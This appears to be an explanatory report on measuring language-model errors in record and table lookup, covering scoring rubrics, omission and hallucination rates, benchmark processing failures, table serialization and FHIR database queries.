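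Each question has about 15 checks. For a *strict list*, such as a dish's core ingredients, every item gets its own check. For a *flexible list*, such as dishes that use a given ingredient, the main check asks only for a minimum number, and further items earn less important credit. A language model then marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. The score for a group of checks is:

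Score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

An answer that meets six checks and omits four scores 6/10, or 0.60. If it contradicts one of those four instead of omitting it, the score is (6 − 2)/(6 + 3 + 2), or 0.36. Chen and colleagues calculate this score separately for three levels of importance and weight them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so that minor background facts can't make up for a missing main answer.

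| Model | GAMUT score | Met | Partly met | Missing | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 55.2% | 11.5% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 45.3% | 13.5% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8 | 52.1% | 11.5% | 30.5% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 14.2% | 9.2% | 68.3% | 8.3% |

All 14 models in the study left out far more than they got wrong. The penalty for contradictions affects the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 met fewer checks than Gemini 2.5 Pro but finished ahead of it. If the scoring penalized contradictions no more than omissions, counted partly met checks as half and weighted all checks equally, Gemini 2.5 Pro would lead by about 58% to 52%.

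Part of the shortfall comes from the models failing to recognise the object in the photograph. When the researchers named the object in the question, most models gained between 10 and 20 points.

Weighting facts by importance also makes sense for records, since a hospital might reasonably care more about a missing allergy than a missing postcode. The rest of the method fits less well, because a question that asks for all matching records always calls for a strict list. GAMUT also mainly measures recall. A false item outside the expected list doesn't lower the score unless it contradicts one of the checks, so a model could add Calvorin to the Nordvik list without penalty.

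### Omission and hallucination rates have different denominators

In the Nordvik example, the model returned four medicines, one of them false, and left out two of the five true ones. The false share is 25% and the missing share is 40%. They can't be added to make an error rate of 65%, because the first is a share of the model's answer and the second is a share of the true items in the register.

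The same problem affects two widely reported figures from medicine. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, based on doctors' checks of 450 clinical notes that a language model wrote from consultation transcripts. The task is summarization, so the figures don't apply directly to record lookup, but they show how the choice of denominator affects a comparison.

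| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 | 1,712 |
| Denominator | 12,999 sentences in the notes | 49,590 sentences in the transcripts |
| Rate | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Could change diagnosis or treatment | 84 | 286 |

Omissions are nine times as common as hallucinations when counted per note, but only a little over twice as common when expressed as percentages. The denominator for the omission rate includes every sentence in the long transcripts, although the reviewers counted an omission only if the missing sentence was clinically relevant. Greetings and small talk can therefore only lower the rate. Hallucinations were more likely to be serious (44%, against 17% of omissions), but there were still more than three times as many serious omissions as serious hallucinations.

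Both rates also combine 18 experiments with different instructions and methods, some of which worked badly, so they don't describe any one system that a clinic might use.

*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* uses a different denominator, giving each type of error as a share of all errors. Its researchers uploaded 36 articles about sepsis treatment to three chatbots and asked for background details, such as study design, and outcomes, such as deaths. They called data "missing" if the article contained it but the model didn't extract it, and "incorrect" if, for example, it came from the wrong treatment group or time point. "Fabricated" covered false data they judged to be hallucinated, and "other" covered the remaining errors. The table gives averages over three sessions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

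| Share of errors | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background: missing | 67.3% (52.5–82.1) | 57.7% (42.7–72.6) | 39.5% (0.0–86.4) |
| Background: fabricated | 2.7% (0.0–6.0) | 0.7% (0.0–2.8) | 14.4% (0.0–38.1) |
| Outcomes: missing | 83.4% (74.7–92.2) | 73.3% (31.0–100.0) | 92.6% (80.4–100.0) |
| Outcomes: fabricated | 4.5% (0.0–9.8) | 10.0% (0.0–37.8) | 3.9% (0.0–13.4) |

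For outcomes, missing data was clearly more common than fabrication. Most differences between models are too uncertain to interpret. Gemini's share of missing background data, for instance, could be anywhere from 0% to 86%. The researchers ran the models in May and June 2024, so the figures don't reliably describe current systems.

The share of a model's errors that are omissions is a poor measure of how often it leaves something out. In the first session, ChatGPT-4o missed 62 of the 208 outcome values to be extracted (30%), while Claude missed 26 (12.5%). Missing data still made up a larger share of Claude's outcome errors (83.9%, compared with 80.5% for ChatGPT-4o), but only because Claude made few errors of any kind.

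The background figures probably understate omissions as well. The reviewers recorded no error if a model extracted roughly 80% or more of the information correctly, so a description could omit up to about a fifth of the information and still count as error-free.

### Fewer hallucinations, more unanswered questions

Having a model answer only from a trusted source can reduce hallucinations, but the model may then decline questions that the source could answer. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, measured this with 62 Japanese-language questions about cancer, 31 of which were covered by the website of Japan's national Cancer Information Service. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with passages from that website, with Google search results, and with no source at all.

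| Chatbot | Covered: answered | Covered: hallucinated | Not covered: answered | Not covered: hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer website, GPT-4 | 22 of 31 | 0 | 0 of 31 | 0 |
| Cancer website, GPT-3.5 | 30 of 31 | 2 | 0 of 31 | 0 |
| Google, GPT-4 | 14 of 31 | 2 | 16 of 31 | 6 |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 28 of 31 | 3 | 22 of 31 | 11 |
| No source, GPT-4 | 31 of 31 | 12 | 31 of 31 | 11 |
| No source, GPT-3.5 | 31 of 31 | 15 | 31 of 31 | 10 |

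With the cancer website as its source, GPT-4 answered 22 of the 62 questions. Of its 40 non-answers, 31 were correct because the website had nothing on those topics, and the other nine were failures. GPT-3.5 had only one such failure but hallucinated twice, while GPT-4 never did. With so few questions, the difference in hallucinations could easily be chance.

A typical non-answer was that the provided text did not contain the information. If the cancer website did contain it, the non-answer was a false "not recorded", and Nishisako and colleagues suggest faulty retrieval as one possible cause. The Google results can't be divided this way, because the researchers sorted the questions by what the cancer website covered, and a search might find an answer elsewhere or fail to find one.

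Non-answers also complicate comparisons of hallucination rates. The Google chatbots hallucinated on 13% of all 62 questions with GPT-4 and 23% with GPT-3.5. Among the questions they answered, the rates were 27% (8 of 30) and 28% (14 of 50), so GPT-4's advantage came almost entirely from answering less often.

Hallucinations and omissions can fall together. Between two of their experiments, each with 25 consultations, Asgari and colleagues rewrote the instructions to ask for more detail and to have the model write "unknown" where the transcript did not give a condition's status. Serious hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, and serious omissions from 24 to 10.

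## What counts as a processing failure, and should the model be charged for it?

In the invented comparison of two models, 12 of Model B's 40 failures were processing failures, which left the evaluator with no answer to score. The table shows the forms these failures can take for a question about Calvorin 20 mg. It includes refusals because software often fails to distinguish them from processing failures.

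| What comes back | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected call | An error message from the service that runs the model | Processing failure |
| Timed-out call | Nothing within the time limit | Processing failure |
| Empty reply | A reply with no text in it | Processing failure |
| Cut-off reply | "The approval date of Calvorin 20 mg is" | Processing failure |
| Unreadable format | The right date in bold, when the parser accepts only text between two tags | Processing failure |
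| Refusal | "I can't answer questions about medicines." | Abstention |

A file that the software cannot open also counts as a processing failure, but a file that it misreads without reporting an error does not, because the model still gives a normal-looking answer.

A refusal is an abstention rather than a processing failure, because anyone can see that the model declined. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from Japanese medical exam questions that relied on them. A small share of the replies from GPT-5 models were refusals rather than replies that the parser couldn't read. Forcing the models to guess confirmed that they were uncertain. Declining to describe a missing X-ray is sensible, and it would be a mistake to count it as a software error.

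### Finding the cause

An empty reply doesn't show what went wrong. The cause may be the model, the service that runs it, or the evaluator's own prompt, settings or parser (the program that picks the answer out of the reply).

Evaluators' own mistakes can greatly distort a model's score. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. These benchmarks test knowledge and analysis rather than record lookup, but a lookup test needs the same kind of software to run it. In one of them, CyberMetric, the prompt told models to reply in the format "ANSWER: X", where X stood for the letter of the chosen option. Foundation-Sec, a model specialised in cybersecurity, gave empty replies to 490 of the 500 questions and scored 1.0%, while the median for the unaffected models was 91.9%. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder,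 including the X, on 404 questions, and two other models also failed on most questions. All four gave valid replies once the researchers removed the placeholder.

A score of 1.0% is not evidence of how much a model knows about security when 98% of its replies are blank. One could argue that the four models still deserved their low scores, since the other six understood the instruction, but Berriche and colleagues found that none of the eight benchmarks sets out to test whether models follow a format.

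Settings caused similar failures. The software for RedSage-Bench stopped each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, and that reasoning contains a line break, so the software cut it off before it answered, and it scored 0.0%. It scored 85.9% without the stop rule and with enough room to finish. Another benchmark, SecEval, limited replies to five tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The service running GPT-5.4 didn't accept limits below 16, so it rejected all 2,189 calls. SecEval's software saved the error messages as answers, searched them for the letters A to D, and found enough accidental matches to score GPT-5.4 at 0.3%. Raising the limit to 16 tokens brought the score to 81.4%.

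The SecEval case is worrying because the failures went into the results as ordinary wrong answers. The same thing happened in the SECURE benchmark, where the model Primus-Merged often repeated the list of options or gave an explanation. The parser took the first option letter it found, which could come from the repeated list. A lookup parser that took the first date in a reply would make the same mistake if the question was about Calvorin 20 mg and the model replied "Calvorin 10 mg was approved on 14 March 2016, and Calvorin 20 mg on 2 June 2019". It would record a misreference although the model had answered correctly. Evaluators should read a sample of raw replies before they trust a count of hallucinations.

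Sometimes the service is probably to blame for an empty reply. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 800 mathematical problems from wireless communications. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro returned no text on 196 of them (24.5%), and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash returned none on 350 (43.8%). A service normally reports why a reply ended, giving the reason as "length" if the model ran out of tokens. For these replies the reason was blank. Li and colleagues concluded that the fault was probably in the API, the interface through which software calls the model, and left both models out of the main comparison. The blank field is evidence against a token limit, the most obvious alternative, but it doesn't identify the actual fault.

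Failures caused by token limits are harder to blame on one party. In the same tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.25% with a limit of 2,048 tokens and 86.88% with a limit of 16,384. Only 21 of its 800 replies under the lower limit were empty. The visible replies averaged only 435 characters because the model had used most of its tokens on reasoning before answering. An evaluator who counted only empty replies would have found a failure rate below 3%, even though the lower limit reduced the score by more than 45 points. The evaluator chose the limit, so the lower score is a poor measure of what the model can do. But someone who can use only 2,048 tokens per question could fairly count the failures against the model.

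All three causes appear in Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, which tests 28 models on Australian clinical rules. Each model answers every question twice, once from memory and once with the text of the rule supplied. Of 7,952 results, 38 had no score:

- 28 came from one question for which the evaluator had supplied an outdated rule.
- Four came from the service, as three timeouts and one rejected call.
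- Six were unreadable replies from two Claude models. Two of these contained two complete answers, the second correcting the first.

Epstein describes the six unreadable replies as real model behaviour. They make up less than a sixth of the 38 cases, so counting all 38 against the models would have been wrong.

### When the parser misses a good answer

Parsers can also reject replies that contain an answer, as figures in MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* show. MedVision is a benchmark in which models take measurements from medical images, and its parser accepts an answer only between two specified tags. The parser rejected 23.0% of 43,938 replies about tumours and other lesions, and 26.2% of 37,080 replies about angles and distances.

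The developers then had a second language model reread every reply and look for an answer in any format. For Llama-3.2-11B, the share of lesion replies with a readable answer rose from 14.5% to 97.9%, so nearly all of the model's missing answers were there in another format. These figures don't measure accuracy, because a readable measurement can still be wrong.

A second model that rereads replies might invent an answer or favour correct ones. MedVision guards against this by hiding the image and the correct measurement from the second model and requiring it to quote the sentence containing the answer. A program then checks that the quote appears in the original reply and takes the number from it. The second model also can't change any answer that the strict parser has already read. MedVision separates the remaining replies into those that state no answer, which are the tested model's errors,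 and those for which the rereading failed, which are the evaluator's errors and make up about 0.4% of all replies.

Whether a rescued answer should earn credit depends on how people will use the model. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, count unreadable replies as failures because software that cannot parse a reply cannot use it. They asked three successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. On IFBench, a set of those questions that tests how well models follow detailed instructions, the score fell 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points under looser scoring that tolerates differences in surface format. Nearly all of the IFBench decline was therefore in exact formatting.

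A hospital that feeds replies straight into a database would need the strict score, but the looser one would be more useful to a pharmacist who reads them on a screen. Reporting both scores takes little extra work, since they use the same replies.

### Conflicting rules

Evaluators who identify the same kinds of failure may score them differently. Xu and Wu put each response into exactly one of six categories: correct, wrong, format failure, refusal, cut-off reply and API error. They exclude only API errors from the denominator. *Benchy* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarking software that labels each result "valid", "invalid output" or "execution error". An execution error may be a timeout or a service fault. The software records a blank score for both kinds of failure but adds zero to the total for each, so they stay in the denominator.

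| Evaluator | Counted as not correct | Left out of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Wu | Refusals, cut-off replies and format failures | API errors |
| Daniel and colleagues | Invalid outputs, timeouts and service errors | Nothing, but faulty test data stops the run |
| Berriche and colleagues, in their own scoring software | Empty and unreadable replies | Failures of the model grader |
| Epstein | Questions the model declined | Unreadable replies, timeouts, service errors and results based on the outdated rule |

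The categories also differ. In Benchy, a reply that lacks a required field counts as an invalid output and scores zero, even if every other field is right. A reply that gave the approval date of Calvorin 20 mg but had no field for the storage limit would be a processing failure under Benchy's rules, but here it is an omission.

Counting service errors against the model makes sense in a test of a product, because the model's abilities don't help a customer who gets no answer. For comparing models, a better default is Xu and Wu's rule, which counts replies the model wrote badly but not calls that never reached it. Epstein's rule is more lenient, since it excludes replies that the paper itself attributes to the models. Neither rule works when the evaluator's prompt or settings caused the failure. In that case the evaluator has to fix the fault and rerun the test, as Berriche and colleagues did.

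Sometimes it barely matters how processing failures are scored. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) extracted an answer from 99.9% of replies in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They found that models scored 3.4 points higher on average through an API than through the matching chat website. Scoring the remaining 0.1% differently could not explain a gap of that size.

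### The denominator and the missing answers

Models A and B each answered 160 of 200 items correctly, but Model A had four processing failures and Model B had 12. If these failures stay in the denominator, both models have an accuracy of 80.0%. If the evaluator excludes them, Model A's accuracy rises to 160/196, or 81.6%, and Model B's to 160/188, or 85.1%. Exclusion therefore puts Model B 3.5 points ahead, even though it failed to produce an answer more often.

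Excluding missing answers amounts to assuming that the model would have got them right at the same rate as the others. For Model B, that means assuming that about 10 of the 12 lost answers would have been correct. There is a way to avoid any such assumption, which is to calculate the lowest and highest accuracy that the missing answers allow:

- Lowest accuracy = correct / all questions
- Highest accuracy = (correct + missing) / all questions

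The lowest figure comes from counting every missing answer as wrong, and the highest from counting every one as right. Excluding missing answers always gives a figure between these two or equal to one of them. In the table below, the numbers of correct answers for Claude and Gemini are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model and test | Correct | Missing | All questions | Accuracy with exclusions | Lowest | Highest |
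|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 160 | 4 | 200 | 81.6% | 80.0% | 82.0% |
| Model B (invented) | 160 | 12 | 200 | 85.1% | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, AusClinBench | 111 | 2 | 137 | 82.2% | 81.0% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview, WirelessMathBench-XL | 541 | 196 | 800 | 89.6% | 67.6% | 92.1% |
| Gemma-4, vulnerability classification | 2 | 998 | 1,000 | 100.0% | 0.2% | 100.0% |

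The two unreadable replies hardly matter for Claude Fable 5. They leave a 1.5-point range in its score, much smaller than the 12.9-point range (74.9% to 87.8%) that comes from using a limited number of questions. For the Gemini preview, unreadable replies leave a range of 24.5 points. The five leading models in Li and colleagues' comparison scored between 86.5% and 91.3%, so the preview could have ranked above or below all of them, and leaving it out of the ranking was the right decision.

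The Gemma-4 result comes from a task in CTI-Bench, one of the audited benchmarks, in which models match software vulnerabilities to standard types of weakness. The parser could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies, both of them correct. The benchmark excludes unreadable replies, so the model's official score was 100%. Counting them as wrong would have given 0.2%. When Berriche and colleagues reran the task with standardized prompts and scoring, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%. Neither 100% nor 0.2% was a useful estimate, but the range between them correctly shows how little the first run measured.

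The range accounts only for missing answers, not for grading mistakes or the chance that a different set of questions would have given a different result.

### Failures on long or hard records

Excluding processing failures is least reliable when they occur on the hardest questions, and there is good reason to expect that they will. Long records take longer to process and leave less room under a token limit, and a long answer has more chances to break off or lose its format. Suppose 50 of the 200 register questions involve long records, and all 12 of Model B's processing failures occurred on those questions.

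| Records | Questions | Correct | Hallucinations and omissions | Processing failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 150 | 135 | 15 | 0 |
| Long | 50 | 25 | 13 | 12 |
| All | 200 | 160 | 28 | 12 |

Model B is right on 90% of the short records and on 66% of the long ones that produced a scorable answer (25 of 38). If the 12 lost answers had matched that 66%, about eight would have been correct, for an overall accuracy of 83.9%. Excluding the lost answers gives 85.1%, because it removes only long records, which makes the test easier. Even 83.9% may be too high, since the records that caused the failures could well be the hardest of the long ones.

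Epstein dropped one model entirely because of this concern. Qwen 3.8 27B returned 67 empty replies out of 284, so any score would have rested on what Epstein calls a "biased subset" of the questions. Comparing two models only on questions that both answered is fairer, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the hard records are then missing for both. Reporting processing failures by record length would at least show whether they cluster at certain lengths.

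### What retries hide

Many evaluators repeat failed calls. Xu and Wu retried temporary API errors until each call succeeded, and their final table of 135,000 responses lists no API errors. This is reasonable for comparing what models can do. But the table shows only the results after retries, so a customer can't use it to estimate how often a first call would fail or how long a successful answer would take.

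Retries can have a similar effect to exclusion. If Model B's 12 failures were random, repeating those calls would raise its accuracy to about 85% and would take roughly 6% more calls. If the records were too long for the time limit, the same calls would probably fail again. Any answers from the retries might come from attempts where the model happened to reason more briefly, and so be less typical of its normal behaviour.

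Retrying an unreadable reply is harder to justify than retrying a lost connection, because the model has already answered and another attempt lets it replace a bad answer with a better one. If it tends to break the required format on difficult questions, it gets extra attempts on those questions, while a model that writes a readable wrong answer gets only one. Epstein avoided this by leaving the six unreadable Claude replies as they were. An evaluator who retries can limit the problem by saving the first result and the number of attempts for each question, then calculating the score with and without retries.

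## How do errors arise inside tables and databases?

Suppose a hospital record gives a patient's dose as 20 mg and a model answers "40 mg". The model may have read the row for another medicine or made the number up. If software searched a database first, the query may have selected an older prescription, or the search may have missed the linked record that holds the dose. If the model lists eight medicines instead of nine, the cause is just as hard to identify, because the model may have skipped one or the software may have cut the table short before the model received it.

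Each cause needs a different remedy. If a hospital gets short lists because its table was shortened, a new model will return the same short lists.

### Reading a grid as a line of text

A language model receives a table as one long sequence. *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) sets out the row-by-row version, with all the column headers first, then every cell of row 1, then every cell of row 2, and so on. A table with n rows and m columns becomes a sequence of m(n + 1) cells. The medicines register has four entries and six columns, so it becomes 30 cells, beginning like this:

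> Entry, Medicine, Strength, Licence holder, Approval date, Store below, 1, Calvorin, 10 mg, Hale & Orme, 14 March 2016, 25 °C, 2, Calvorin, 20 mg, ...

Values from one row stay together, but neighbouring values from one column end up six places apart. The last approval date comes 24 places after its header. To match a value with its column, the model has to keep track of positions or guess from what the value looks like. Guessing works in this register because only one column contains dates. It would not work in an example from *Beyond Linearization* (2026), where a model asked for the date of a first departure answered "January 3, 2004", from the notes column, instead of 27 February 2004, from the departure date column.

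The order in which a table's cells are written out affects which mistakes a model makes. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, gave three models the same 256-cell tables written either row by row or column by column. The column-by-column version put each header next to its values. The models had to find a row from its value in one column and report its value in another. The row-by-row version scored 42 to 54 percentage points higher on tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, while the column-by-column version scored 35 to 59 points higher on tables with 4 rows and 64 columns.

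Ma and colleagues also traced wrong answers to the cells they came from. When the table was written out row by row, models tended to take a value from the right row but the wrong column. When it was written out column by column, they tended to do the reverse. Recording where a misreferenced value came from is therefore useful, because a run of right-row, wrong-column errors suggests that the layout is causing them.

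### Searching large tables

Tests from 2025 show the same difficulty with wide tables. *MMTU* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 28,136 questions about tables, includes a test in which models must retrieve a simple fact planted in one cell of a large table. The 100 tables each had at least 50 rows and 50 columns. GPT-5 scored 92.0% and DeepSeek-R1 70.3%, while GPT-5-Chat, which does not reason at length before answering, scored 54.6%. Accuracy was 81% with 50 rows and 5 columns but 43% with 5 rows and 50 columns, although both have 250 cells. Xing and colleagues suggest that training on ordinary text leaves models poor at reading down a column. The results of Ma and colleagues point more specifically to the order in which a table is written out, because changing that order reversed the advantage.

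*NEEDLEINATABLE* (Wang et al., 2025) compares ordinary lookup with cell locating, where the question gives only a cell's position. GPT-4o scored 42 points lower on locating than on lookup. DeepSeek-R1 scored 81.0% on lookup and 65.9% on locating, a gap of only 15 points.

Most of DeepSeek-R1's remaining gap came from HTML tables with several levels of headers, where it located only 9.6% of cells. Excluding those tables, its averages would be 80.2% for lookup and 77.2% for locating. The tables also have merged cells, which can make it unclear which column is the fourth, so ambiguous questions may explain part of the drop.

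The researchers also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model gives weight to earlier parts of its text. Some attention fell on cells in the same column and some on nearby cells in the same row. A model can use these patterns to find where a named row and a named column cross without knowing how many rows come before. But when asked to locate cells, models including GPT-4o still did better on the first and last rows than on those in the middle, and accuracy fell as tables grew from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 cells.

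It is less clear that models fail harder table questions because they misread cells. Wang and colleagues trained two small models on 12,000 examples of locating and looking up cells. The models' average accuracy on four other table benchmarks rose by 14.6 points, but their accuracy on the original cell questions rose by only 3.8 points. The examples included step-by-step reasoning written by GPT-4o, so the models may have learned mainly to reason more carefully.

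*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) gives stronger evidence that columns are not always the source of error. The study hid the answer column among up to 60 others, and the model found and copied it almost perfectly at most table widths. However, the model had example rows to learn from, which an ordinary lookup question doesn't provide.

*MMTU* has two conflicting breakdowns of the causes of errors. The researchers produced one by examining ten questions from each task themselves, and o4-mini produced the other by sorting about 11,000 of its own wrong answers.

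| Cause | Researchers' sample | o4-mini's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Table understanding | 38% | 25.6% |
| Reasoning and coding | 28% | 40.3% |
| Knowledge | 18% | 16.4% |
| Other | 15% | 11.7% |

The samples differ, because the researchers gave every task equal weight, while o4-mini's errors came mostly from tasks that were large or hard for it. The model's labels are also inconsistent, since it assigned 28.3% of errors to confused rows or columns but only 25.6% to table understanding, the broader category that includes them. Neither breakdown is specific to lookup, because many of the tasks require writing code, and the researchers' examples of poor table understanding include filling in "D. H. McFadden" where the rest of the column has full names.

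### Misquoted and skipped values

A more direct way to study misreading is to check the values that a model quotes while it works. Yang and colleagues did this in their June 2026 study of *data referencing errors*, which they divide into incorrect citation and omitted information. A model grader, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, applied two checks to each response:

1. Does every value quoted from the table exist there, and does it belong to the row and column that the response gives for it?
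2. If the response tries to list all rows, or all rows that meet a condition, are any missing?

The grader, Claude, also received the reference answer, because without it Claude sometimes accepted the model's mistakes. In one case a model reported that the Soviet Union had won seven silver medals, a figure taken from the gold column, and Claude detected the error only when it had the reference answer. Three annotators reviewed 100 of the grader's judgments and found 92.7% correct on average. The table below gives results on WTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables.

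| Model | Correct final answers | Responses with a referencing error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.4% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.1% | 14.0% |
| Table-R1-Zero-7B | 76.1% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.8% | 35.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55.7% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.3% | 17.6% |

The grader is wrong about 7% of the time, so the exact figure for gpt-oss-20b is uncertain, but grader error cannot easily explain the larger differences. Table-R1-Zero-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with extra training on table questions. That training raised accuracy by 33 points without reducing referencing errors. A response counts as faulty if it has even one such error, so models that write out more of their reasoning have more chances to make one.

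Table format made some difference to Qwen3-8B's accuracy, with referencing errors in 17.5% of responses for CSV tables, 14.3% for Markdown and 14.0% for JSON. Repeated column names can't fully explain the difference, because JSON can repeat the name beside each value but Markdown gives it only once, and their error rates were similar.

Instructing Qwen3-8B not to omit, misquote or invent anything only reduced its error rate from 14.0% to 12.5%. Checking its own work didn't reliably help either. In one example, it listed every row of a 20-row table except the sixteenth, then recounted several times with the same row missing.

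A *critic* worked better. This is a second model that checks each part of a response and has the first model rewrite any part that contains a referencing error, up to eight times. The largest gain was 12.0 points, for Distill-Qwen-7B on the TableBench benchmark, but that critic had the reference answers, which nobody has in normal use. A small critic trained to work without them raised the score by 6.9 points on the same test. For Qwen3-8B on WTQ, the gains from the two critics were 1.8 and 1.1 points, respectively.

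Those small gains suggest that referencing errors appeared in more wrong answers than they caused. About a third of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on WTQ, or 7.5% of all its answers, contained a referencing error. If a misquoted or skipped value had been the only reason those answers were wrong, a perfect critic could have raised accuracy by about 7.5 points. The actual critic was imperfect, but many of those answers would probably have been wrong even without the referencing error.

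### Queries that miss the record

A database is usually too large to give a model whole, so the model has to search it. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of search with 2,931 questions from clinicians about real, anonymized patients. The average patient had about 9,000 entries in FHIR, the health data format, or roughly 3 million tokens. FHIR splits information across linked entries, so a prescription, for example, may contain only a link to a separate entry that has the medicine's name.

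The benchmark lists the entries needed for each question, so it can score the search separately from the answer. In the table of o4-mini results below, precision and recall apply to the retrieved entries, not to the items in an answer.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, using a query the model writes | 0.46 | 0.43 | 25% |
| One search, fetching all entries of one type | 0.41 | 0.58 | 22% |
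| The same, with code to analyse the entries | 0.41 | 0.58 | 33% |
| Repeated searches | 0.33 | 0.71 | 20% |
| Repeated searches, with code | 0.35 | 0.68 | 50% |

Repeated searches without code had the highest recall and the lowest accuracy. Adding code left recall almost unchanged but raised accuracy from 20% to 50%, so many of the failures without code must have happened after the search. The small model that Knorr and colleagues trained to search FHIR records reached 76.7% on its own test set, so accuracy above 50% is possible on questions about these records.

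Lee and colleagues also found that answers were more often correct when the search returned fewer irrelevant entries, even among questions with perfect recall. They conclude that irrelevant entries impair the model's reasoning. That is plausible, but precision also varied greatly by subject. With the best method, it was 0.84 for diagnoses and 0.02 for observations such as laboratory tests, so the low-precision questions may have been harder.

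Three of the paper's examples show how different faults lead to similar answers.

| Question | Where the model looked | Where the information was | Model's answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many ostomy outputs since a given date? | Procedures | Observations | 0 | 68 |
| How many famotidine prescriptions in the last hospital visit? | A name field in the prescription | A separate medicine entry linked to the prescription | 0 | 1 |
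| When was the respiratory rate first below 23 today? | Observations with a standard code | Observations with the hospital's own code | None found | 02:00 |

All three answers are false reports that nothing matched. A user could not tell that the first model searched the wrong type of entry, the second didn't follow a link, and the third searched too narrowly. Models often failed to follow links. On questions about medicines, even the best method retrieved only 20% of the needed entries and answered 14% of the questions correctly.

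Another approach keeps the patient's data away from the model. In *FHIRPath-QA*, Frew, Bheda and Tripp (2026) had models write queries in FHIRPath, a language for selecting items from FHIR data, and had software run them. This prevents the model from misreading a row or inventing a dose, but its query can still request the wrong data. A common mistake was using fields that don't exist. When asked for a patient's last care unit up to 2144, one model searched for a date in the location entries. Those entries have no dates, so the query returned nothing. The visit entries would have led to the correct answer, the cardiac vascular intensive care unit.

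A bad query can also return a value that is in the database but is the wrong answer. In one example, the task was to find when a patient had last had an intravenous prescription "until last year", with the current date set in September 2137. The model's query included dates up to the end of 2137 instead of 2136, so it returned a prescription from 2 September 2137 instead of the one from 14 December 2136. A grader would label this a misreference, which implies that the model read the wrong row, but the model wrote the query without reading any rows.

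Date errors of this kind made up as much as 30% of some trained models' mistakes. A few may be disagreements about what the question means. For a question about events "since 10 years ago", with the date set to 12 March 2116, the reference query started on 1 January 2106 and the model's on 12 March 2106. The model's reading is at least as natural. Both queries returned the same count, so the answer passed, but the same query could have failed for another patient.

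Frew and colleagues compared having the model write queries with having it read the retrieved data itself. On questions worded by clinicians, o4-mini got 35% right by writing queries and 33% by reading. But 36% of the reading attempts failed visibly because the records were too long for the model, compared with 9% of the query attempts, where most failures came from invalid queries. Excluding those failures, reading scored 51% and queries 39%. Which method scores higher therefore depends on how many patients have very long records. Training improved query writing, raising GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 27% to 79% on new wordings of familiar questions, but performance fell on types of entry absent from the training data.

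### Faulty and surprising data

Sometimes the model finds the right cell, but the data in it is wrong. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, from October 2026, uses tables with five kinds of deliberately added faults: missing values, bad values, outliers, formatting errors and logical inconsistencies. Most of its questions need a calculation, such as an average, so its accuracy figures don't apply directly to lookup.

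In the first experiment, three models had to identify every row with a fault that could affect the answer. The researchers moved those rows around without changing the data or the correct answer. GPT-5 Mini found all the faulty rows 43.9% of the time when they were near the beginning of the table and 60.6% when they were near the end. The other two models improved by about 12 points each. Spreading the faulty rows out lowered the success rate by 8 to 16 points. Perhaps a strange value is easier to recognise after many normal ones, which would explain why models did worse at the beginning of a table here but well there in the cell-locating test.

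Models had trouble repairing faults as well as finding them. In a second experiment, they answered 154 questions using the original table, a table with the faults marked, or a table with the faults already repaired. Marking the faults made little difference. When models used code for the calculations, they scored 39 to 59 points higher on repaired tables than on marked ones, even though the instructions for marked tables told them to correct each fault or exclude its row. The researchers' own method has a model inspect five shuffled copies of the table and then gives it detailed guidance on repairs. It raised accuracy by 4 to 19 points across five models but needed several extra calls per question.

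When a plain lookup question points to a faulty cell, the evaluator has to decide in advance what counts as a good answer. If the register gave Calvorin 20 mg an approval date of 2 June 2109, a model that copied the date would be faithful to the register, while one that answered "2 June 2019" would probably be right. The best reply would give the recorded date and point out that it must be a mistake, but a grader that accepts only a single value might reject it.

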